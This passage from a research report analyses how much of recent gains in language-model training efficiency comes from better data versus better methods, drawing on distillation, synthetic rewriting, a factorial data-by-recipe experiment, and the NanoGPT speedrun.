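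The rewrites lowered the average over 16 kinds of text from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. A third of this improvement came from computer code, where the figure fell from 1.106 to 0.694. Wikipedia text improved only from 0.726 to 0.716, and C4 did not improve. SmolLM2's training text had included far more code than FineWeb-Edu contains, so its rewrites probably passed on some of what it had learned from that code. Someone examining only the new corpus would see improved versions of familiar web pages and miss the contribution of SmolLM2's training text.

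The second experiment removed most of this outside knowledge. For each model, Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter of the same size on the same 5 billion tokens of web text. They then used a stronger model's rewrites of 1,000 documents to teach it to follow instructions. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, training on a mixture of original and rewritten text beat the best result from repeating the original text alone. Further passes over the original text made those models worse, so counting the compute for the rewriter's single training pass would not reverse the result.

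This gain is closer to method progress than the first one, although the model reads different text in both cases. The developer found a way to turn compute into more useful text without collecting anything new, but generating that text takes a lot of compute. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites at the largest budget was 71 percent, and by the formula, writing them used about a third of the compute. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gives similar proportions for another method. Training and running the generator took 26.7 percent of the total compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2 percent for one with 1.1 billion. The whole process used 5.0 times as much compute as repeating the text for the smaller model and 2.6 times as much for the larger one.

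Rewriting also helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM's web text instead of FineWeb-Edu. The gains from filtering and rewriting may therefore overlap, in which case multiplying them would overstate their combined effect.

### Lower costs without a higher ceiling

Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that distillation breaks the usual meaning of effective compute because it does not raise the best ability achievable with a compute budget. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying that by a 30-fold distillation gain would give an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although nobody could yet train a model as good as that figure implies.

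A student can do better than its teacher, as Busbridge and colleagues observed in some runs. Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model also predicted 10 of the 16 kinds of text better than SmolLM2 did, with about a tenth of the compute, though it was slightly worse on average. Neither result refutes Ho's point, which is about the best model that a given budget can produce. The experiment with same-size rewriters is a more serious exception, because rewriting raised the best result that anyone had obtained from a fixed stock of text. Ho's limit therefore applies better to copying a stronger model than to synthetic text in general.

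### Estimates with and without distilled models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate, because it aims to relate a model's ability to the compute of its final training run. It describes a model's capability score as

score = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data together. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, this is about 6 per year, with a range of 1 to 50. When the researchers put the distilled models back, the estimate was about 5.

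Aaron Scher took the opposite approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 study of models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher considers it unprincipled to exclude distilled models when measuring how quickly others can catch up, since existing models will normally help to train later ones. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The median line shows the required compute falling 16-fold per year. An average that gives more weight to the score levels Scher trusts most shows it falling about 60-fold per year.

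The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold per year, so neither figure is precise. After weighing other evidence, Scher settled on about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. A commenter suspected that the result depended on two models with unusually high compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Removing both lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold.

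As a check, Scher compared two Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which fits the faster estimate. But Qwen3 learned partly from text written by earlier Qwen models, so the comparison shows how little compute it took to train the newer model once the older ones existed. The main analysis uses Epoch AI's compute estimates, which leave out the generation of synthetic data. The analysis also mostly omits post-training compute, and reasoning models score higher by using more compute when they answer.

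Excluding distilled models works only if developers disclose distillation, and they often do not. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. A sample of supposedly undistilled models may therefore include several distilled ones, and the benefit they got from their teacher models' compute would be counted as an efficiency gain. The small difference between 6-fold and 5-fold is therefore only weak evidence that distillation has little effect on the trend.

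Hidden distillation could also distort k. If a developer secretly trained its smaller models on outputs from its largest one, they would score unusually well for their compute, and extra compute would seem to matter less than it does. With Δb at 0.3, lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the estimated progress from 4.5-fold to 12-fold per year. The Llama 3.1 family has a puzzlingly low k of 0.12, but the researchers who estimated it know of no distillation among the family's smaller models.

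### Problems that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The model learns from text it wrote itself, while the developer supplies the problems and the checking program, or a whole practice environment.

Epoch AI cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. Ho's essay for Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on tests such as GPQA and MATH.

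It is unclear whether to credit the data or the training method. Laboratories buy and build environments much as they do other data, but an environment without worked solutions gives ordinary next-token training almost nothing to learn from. The training method, in turn, cannot work without problems to practice on. On this argument, R1-Zero's 61 points cannot be divided between the two, because both were necessary. In an extreme case, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero produced all its own training games by playing against itself, and few people would call its success data progress.

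The argument is weaker for problems that come with written solutions. Ordinary training on the GSM8K training set raised scores without any reinforcement learning, so those problems have some value by themselves. More generally, a developer can still measure what the problems and the learning algorithm each add from a given starting point, by improving the algorithm with the problems fixed or adding environments with the algorithm fixed. Ho cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues that kept the problems fixed and found that better algorithms changed the slope of the training curve. The two measured contributions may not add up to the total gain, so dividing that gain between them still requires a convention, such as Shapley values.

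Both contributions also depend on the model that enters this stage. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. The same environments could therefore help little one year and a great deal the next, if the starting model is better.

Epoch AI argued in 2026, following the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, that distillation alone is unlikely to give a model reasoning abilities across many kinds of environment. Laboratories trying to catch up will probably still have to build environments and run large-scale reinforcement learning. This suggests that environments matter, but it does not show how much compute a better set of environments would save.

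Models have also begun to build the environments. Kimi K2's developers used models to generate the tools, the tasks and the scoring criteria, and the usual ways of counting training compute do not fully capture this work. They also leave out the compute for reward models, separate networks that grade a model's attempts. Ho says automated researchers might speed up AI progress just by building better environments, but does not know how far this could go. If so, the supply of this data will depend less on what laboratories pay human experts and more on how much compute the laboratories can spare to make it.

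## Experiments that vary the data and the method separately

Most studies of training efficiency change either the data or the method, and most pairs of released models differ in both. In a factorial experiment, researchers train a model on every combination. An old and a new dataset and an old and a new method require four models. The two models trained with the old method show how much the new data helps under that method, and the other two show how much it helps under the new one. If these amounts differ, the changes interact, and no single number describes how much the new data helps.

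Beren Millidge had proposed a test of this kind, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI had also wanted experiments that accounted for better data. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published the results of such a test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han chose one open model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. Each recipe includes the architecture, optimizer, initialization and learning-rate schedule. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The corpora range from OpenWebText, which has only about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered a far larger crawl with a trained classifier. The seven recipes and seven corpora make 49 combinations.

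Patel and Han trained models with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP would train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer, and Patel and Han tuned the learning rates so that an old recipe would not score worse merely because its settings suited a different model size. They evaluated the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

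To get a compute multiplier from such scores, a researcher plots score against compute for each corpus and compares the compute needed to reach the same score. Suppose a model trained on the old corpus scores 40 with 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a model trained on the new corpus reaches 40 with 8.3 × 10¹⁷. The new corpus has then cut the compute needed by a factor of 12. The researcher could instead start from the new model's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP and estimate how much compute the old corpus would need to match it, but in this example that means extending the old curve to about 10²⁰ FLOP, where nobody trained a model. The two methods give the same multiplier only if the curves are parallel.

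At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Patel and Han found that six years of improvements in data gave a 12.0-fold gain, or 1.51-fold a year, and six years of improvements in methods gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold a year. When data and methods advanced together, the gain was 1.57-fold a year.

The headline comparison is that data contributed 3.24 times as much as methods, based on gains of 12.0 and 3.7. The difference is smaller on a logarithmic scale, where data accounts for 66 percent of the total if the two gains multiply.

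### Why the separate gains do not match the joint one

The two gains do not appear to multiply, however. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is 44, but the joint rate of 1.57-fold a year gives a total gain of only about 15 over six years. The joint rate is presumably the sixth root of the total gain, since the separate yearly rates are the sixth roots of 12.0 and 3.7.

One possible reason is that the starting points differ. Patel and Han do not say which recipe they held fixed when they measured the 12.0 gain from new text, or which corpus they held fixed when they measured the 3.7 gain from new methods. Suppose they measured the first with GPT-2's recipe and the second on UltraFineWeb. Together, those two steps lead from the oldest combination to the newest, so at any given score the product of the gains would have to equal the joint gain. The same is true if they used OLMo 2's recipe for the first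 and OpenWebText for the second. The gap between the product of 44 and the joint gain of 15 therefore suggests that both measurements started from the oldest combination or that both ended at the newest. If both started from the oldest, new text and new methods each add less once the other has improved. If both ended at the newest, each adds more.

Data's share then depends on which improvement comes first. The shares below are calculated from the published multipliers; Patel and Han do not report them. The calculation assumes that both separate gains start from GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText.

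| Order of the changes | Gain from data | Gain from methods | Data's share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first, then methods | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Methods first, then data | 4.1 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Shapley average | 7.0 | 2.15 | 72% |

In the first row, new text has already brought a gain of 12, so new methods can add only 15/12, or 1.25. In the second, new methods bring 3.7 and leave 15/3.7, or 4.1, for the text. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

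data's log gain = ½ [ln 12.0 + (ln 15 − ln 3.7)] = 1.94

The total is ln 15, or 2.71, and 1.94 is 72 percent of that. If both measurements instead ended at the newest combination, 12.0 would be the value of data when it comes second. The 92 and 52 percent would then swap, but their average would still be 72 percent.

Such a convention produces a number but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Someone who had GPT-2's recipe in 2019 and could improve only one thing would care about the separate gains. Someone already using OLMo 2's recipe would want to know how much the newer text adds, which may be a factor of 12 or 4, depending on how Patel and Han measured it.

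Noise is the other obvious explanation. If a score rises by 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the threefold difference between 44 and 15 corresponds to only 2.4 points, spread over several curves. Benchmark scores of small models can easily be off by a point or so. The exact shares therefore deserve little weight, but data has the larger share in both orders, if only barely in one.

### What the additive fit shows

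Patel and Han, by contrast, conclude that the gains from the recipe and the corpus are mostly independent. They fitted a linear model to the scores from every combination of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, treating each score as the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect. The model explained 88 percent of the variance in scores.

This doesn't contradict the gap between 44 and 15, because scores can add up without compute gains multiplying. Suppose that with 10¹⁹ FLOP the new corpus adds 5.40 points to the score, the new recipe adds 2.84, and both together add exactly 8.24. If every curve rises by 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gains are

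10^(5.40/5) = 12.0, 10^(2.84/5) = 3.7 and 10^(8.24/5) = 44

But suppose the curve for the new corpus with the new recipe is steeper and rises by 7 points per tenfold increase in compute. The developer then loses points faster when cutting compute, and returns to the old score after a reduction of 10^(8.24/7), or 15-fold. The points are still additive at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but a 40 percent difference in slope has lowered the estimated reduction from 44-fold to 15-fold. Curves fitted to noisy scores over two orders of magnitude of compute could differ that much by chance.

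The 88 percent figure is also less decisive than it sounds. Each combination of recipe and corpus had only one run, so we can't tell whether the remaining 12 percent is noise or an interaction between the two. If the fit gave every recipe and every corpus its own effect, it had 12 adjustable parameters besides the overall average for 49 scores, and would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. Correcting for this would lower the figure to about 84 percent, which is still high.

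More importantly, the fit can be good because one of the two effects is large. If the corpora alone explained 76 percent of the variance and the recipes another 12, the unexplained 12 percent would be as large as the recipes' contribution. Three or four runs per combination would settle how much of that remainder is interaction between corpus and recipe, and would cost little by the field's standards.

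### Recipes that were built to grow

The 3.7 figure covers a narrow range of methods. The comparison begins with GPT-2, so it leaves out the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. It also leaves out the Chinchilla reallocation, because every combination gets its best model size. This matters little here, since the reallocation saves almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP by Gundlach and colleagues' formula. All the combinations share a tokenizer, so the figure also excludes any gain from better tokenizers.

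The largest omission may be mixture-of-experts, since the final recipe, OLMo 2's, is for dense models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from mixture-of-experts at twofold, and the Qwen Team's comparison of its own models implies about fivefold. If this gain simply multiplied the 3.7-fold algorithmic gain, data's share would fall from 66 percent to 55 percent with the twofold estimate and 46 percent with the fivefold one. Both estimates come from experiments at other scales, so they give only a rough idea of how sensitive the result is.

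Patel and Han think the main contribution of architecture research was to make larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, gradients can explode or vanish, chips can run out of memory, and training can become far too slow. Techniques that prevent these failures include changes to normalization and initialization, forms of attention that need less compute, and systems software such as FlashAttention. These techniques may save no compute in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would have worked without them.

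A compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of a method that makes it possible to train larger models. If the old method cannot train a model of the required size, no amount of compute lets it match the new one, and the gain is undefined or infinite. Gundlach and colleagues also note that several methods with modest gains in their tests made training much more stable. The factorial result is therefore a fair measure of how much compute the methods saved in small runs, but it doesn't show that laboratories could have skipped the work on methods.

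### Would better text matter as much in a large run?

Patel and Han expect the gain from better data to shrink with scale because, as in the filtering experiments, large models are less affected by poor text and strict filtering leaves too little text for a long training run. They add that frontier developers train well past the Chinchilla optimum, by up to a factor of 100, which makes the shortage worse.

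Some evidence from larger scales is more favorable to data selection. BETR, the benchmark-matching filter from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, kept a gain of 1.8 to 2.8 over strong existing selections from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Text chosen to match benchmarks other than those tested also beat DCLM-Baseline at every scale. Selection therefore still helped at a thousand times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs, even if the best filter had become looser.

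Another effect works in the opposite direction, but a small experiment cannot detect it. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs fewer tokens than OpenWebText contains, so OpenWebText, the oldest corpus in the grid, is not at a disadvantage for being small. The 12.0 is almost entirely a gain from better text. With GPT-3's training compute and the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, a developer would need about a trillion tokens, or more than 100 passes over OpenWebText. Under the usual discount for repeated text, any number of passes is worth at most about 16 times the original text. At that scale, the newer corpora would do much better simply because they are larger.

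Data quality might therefore matter less in a large run, and data quantity much more. It is hard to say which effect is bigger. Whether the effect of quantity should count as data progress depends on the comparison, and efficiency estimates usually assume that the old-style run could have had as much of the old kind of text as it needed.

Outsiders cannot run the grid at frontier scale, and what the laboratories publish doesn't replace it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine figures that OpenAI released for 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Compute, training data and methods all changed between releases, so the acceleration could come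 from any of them. More code in the training data would by itself lower the loss on this test. OpenAI could separate the causes with four training runs, using an old and a new recipe on both an old and a new corpus.

### The choice of tests

A different set of tests could change how much of the measured gain is attributed to data and how much to methods. Patel and Han acknowledge that OLMES consists of easy questions in English, on which the Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText. The gain from data would have been larger than 12 if they had started from the Pile. On programming tests, the Pile might have done much better than OpenWebText and perhaps better than some of the newer educational corpora.

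Newer corpora also have an advantage on tests like these because their makers, including the DCLM team, often chose filters by the benchmark scores of small models, whereas nobody designed GPT-2's successors to do well on OLMES at 300 million parameters. Part of the 12.0 may therefore come from matching text to multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found they could largely remove this benefit by giving every model the same practice, which would take little compute for 49 small models.

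The sensitivity of OLMES is a separate problem. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations* compared two training mixtures in models with a billion parameters and found that the OLMES tests responded much less to the change in training text than the Core tests used by the DCLM project. This need not bias the multipliers, because if OLMES responds just as weakly to extra compute, a small rise in the score still converts into a large gain. But the weak response makes noise a bigger part of every difference in scores, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with other tests. No other team seems to have published a replication of the full grid.

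### Contests on a fixed corpus

Much more evidence exists about methods, thanks to a public contest. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model on the FineWeb corpus to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time, using eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds in May, and Wang (2026) reports one of 77.34 seconds in June.

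Everyone in the NanoGPT speedrun trains on the same corpus, so better text cannot explain any of the speedup. But contestants may change how they arrange the text. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that aligning training sequences with the starts of documents saved about 3 seconds. This counts as a method by the usual definition, because the developer hasn't changed the corpus, but it does change which pieces of text the model processes together.

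METR sorted the records by the source of their ideas. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas gave a 3.0-fold speedup, and ideas invented for the contest gave a 1.6-fold speedup. The contest has therefore mostly consisted of updating a GPT-2-style model, which makes it a reasonable proxy for progress in methods since 2019. The Muon optimizer, by contrast, spread from the speedrun to frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2.

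In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach attributes most of the 31-fold speedup to needing less arithmetic, and only a factor of about 1.1 to faster execution of the same arithmetic. He used AI models to estimate the operations behind each record. Engineering accounts for a larger share of the speedup in the itemized list from 2025, which covers a shorter period. Changes such as faster attention software and fetching data in advance account for about 9 of the roughly 28 seconds saved, but most of the saving still came from needing less arithmetic.

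The yearly rate depends on the date assigned to the starting code. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is 6.5-fold a year. But the first entry was close to a 2019 design, so Gundlach spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.61-fold a year. METR notes that Parker Whitfill found a similar rate in a separate analysis. Whitfill and Gundlach disagree more about the total gain since OpenAI's original training run. Whitfill estimates a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware, including lower-precision arithmetic and FlashAttention, while Gundlach estimates a 75-fold reduction in cost.

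### Why the speedrun gain is so much larger than 3.7

A 31-fold gain is far larger than the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han found for methods. If methods had brought a 31-fold gain alongside Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data, data's share would be 42 percent instead of 66 percent.

Several differences help explain the gap. The speedrun includes ideas newer than OLMo 2's recipe. Its speedup also includes gains from better tuning, whereas Patel and Han tuned the old recipes as well as the new. METR attributes most of the speedup, about 21-fold, to shallow or moderate ideas, such as adjusting settings and adopting new libraries.

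Contestants also optimize for one model size and one loss. Gundlach reports that the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, considers some of the tricks unlikely to work in larger models. Gundlach's experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain from methods between 2019 and 2023, while the speedrun's average rate implies a 6.77-fold gain over the same years. He attributes the difference partly to over-optimization for the contest, but thinks his experiments probably missed some real improvements too. The true figure for general-purpose methods at this scale is probably between those of the two studies, and nearer to Patel and Han's if the recipe has to work at more than one model size.

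In a narrower version of the contest, contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initialization and some other settings, and they compete to use the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two AI agents made about 10,000 runs on this version in two weeks. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record. This 2 percent gain took about 14,000 hours of chip time, so there may be little left to gain from these settings at this size.

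Q Labs runs a contest with the opposite aim, the NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants again share a dataset, but they try to reach the lowest loss within a generous time limit or with no limit. The one-hour track allows 100 times the compute of a standard single pass over the text. The contest rewards methods that get more out of scarce text, like those Kim and colleagues tested, rather than methods that save compute.

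### When contestants may change the text

Unusually, the leaderboard for Andrej Karpathy's nanochat allows changes to both the data and the method. Entrants try to train a model that matches GPT-2's score on the Core benchmark in the shortest time. From late January to early February 2026, lower-precision arithmetic, a larger batch and changes in model size cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.76, a 1.10-fold speedup. In March, a switch to Nvidia's ClimbMix corpus cut it to 2.02 hours, a 1.37-fold speedup in one step.

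Across these entries, which cover five weeks of one project, data accounts for about three quarters of the progress. But the first entry already included years of better methods, many borrowed from the speedrun, and an educational corpus far better than GPT-2's. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost of training GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, which includes savings from cheaper hardware.

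Gundlach uses Karpathy's earlier reproductions of GPT-2 to estimate what data added over that longer period. Karpathy says OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens, and he matched its HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a three- to fourfold saving. The saving was about tenfold for the smallest GPT-2, if OpenAI also trained it on 100 billion tokens.

Gundlach thinks better text explains only part of this gain. OpenAI probably made about ten passes over its corpus and did not know the best balance between model size and amount of text. After correcting for both, he suspects that text quality alone gave only a two- to fourfold gain, and says this moved him away from the view that most progress comes from better data. Combined with the 30-fold gain from the speedrun, a factor of 2 to 4 gives data 17 to 29 percent of the log gain. Including the gain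 from better use of text raises data's share to 40 percent.

Patel and Han's result seriously challenges the factor of 2 to 4. Their models did not need to repeat OpenWebText, each had a suitable size, and the newest text still produced a 12-fold gain. Their controlled comparison is better evidence than reconstructions of how OpenAI trained GPT-2, about which little is certain, although UltraFineWeb is newer than FineWeb-Edu and the tests differ. Gundlach also allows that FineWeb-Edu may resemble HellaSwag more than GPT-2's text did, and he is more sympathetic to the data view for specialized benchmarks.

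### From 12 percent to 66 percent

Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3,360-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to better methods, and estimate from other studies that better text added at most about threefold. Using that upper figure, data accounts for 12 percent of the combined gain on a log scale. With Patel and Han's separate multipliers for data and methods, the share is 66 percent. The next table shows how the share goes from 12 to 66 percent, one change at a time. Both shares were calculated for this report from the studies' figures, assuming that the gains multiply.

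| Comparison | Gain from methods | Gain from data | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, from the LSTMs of 2012 to the 2023 frontier | 3,360 | 3 | 12% |
| Start from a Transformer instead of an LSTM | 9.5 | 3 | 33% |
| Leave out the Chinchilla reallocation | 2.6 | 3 | 54% |
| Leave out mixture-of-experts | 1.3 | 3 | 81% |
| Replace both gains with Patel and Han's | 3.7 | 12.0 | 66% |

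Most of the apparent disagreement is about which changes to include. When the comparison covers only dense Transformers of the right size, Gundlach and colleagues' figures give data an even larger share than Patel and Han's do. The 81 percent figure for data is fragile because it depends on a method gain of only 1.3 times. Their individual training curves imply a gain of 2.7 times, which would lower data's share to 53 percent.

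The last row still differs in substance from the one above it. Patel and Han found larger gains from both data and methods, at least partly because they included newer recipes and corpora. Even using 12 instead of 3 for data, data would account for only 23 percent of the gain since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is the largest source of the gain over that longer period, whatever we assume about text.

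The gain from that switch is uncertain, but the uncertainty has only a moderate effect on data's share. In a sensitivity test, Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two networks' scaling exponents by 25 percent. The total gain from methods ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, which, with a threefold gain from data, puts data's share between 15 and 9 percent. Data's share depends more on the scale of training. For runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, they count a total gain of 76-fold, including the threefold gain from data, and data's share is 25 percent.

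Similar yearly rates can hide differences in what they include. Patel and Han's joint rate is 1.57-fold, the speedrun's is 1.61-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply 1.58-fold at around 10¹⁸ FLOP. Patel and Han's rate includes better text and starts from a Transformer. The other two exclude better text, but Gundlach and colleagues' includes the switch from LSTMs. Gundlach calls the match between their rate and the speedrun's suspiciously close. Steven Byrnes objects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to a similar coincidence among faster estimates, one of which concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

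The two studies also use different measures of performance. Gundlach and colleagues measure methods by loss on C4, but their threefold figure for data comes from benchmark scores, so the 12 percent combines two scales. Patel and Han use OLMES for both methods and data. If better methods improve loss and benchmark scores by different amounts, as happened when the NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's on loss but not on OLMES, part of the remaining difference between the two studies comes from the choice of test.
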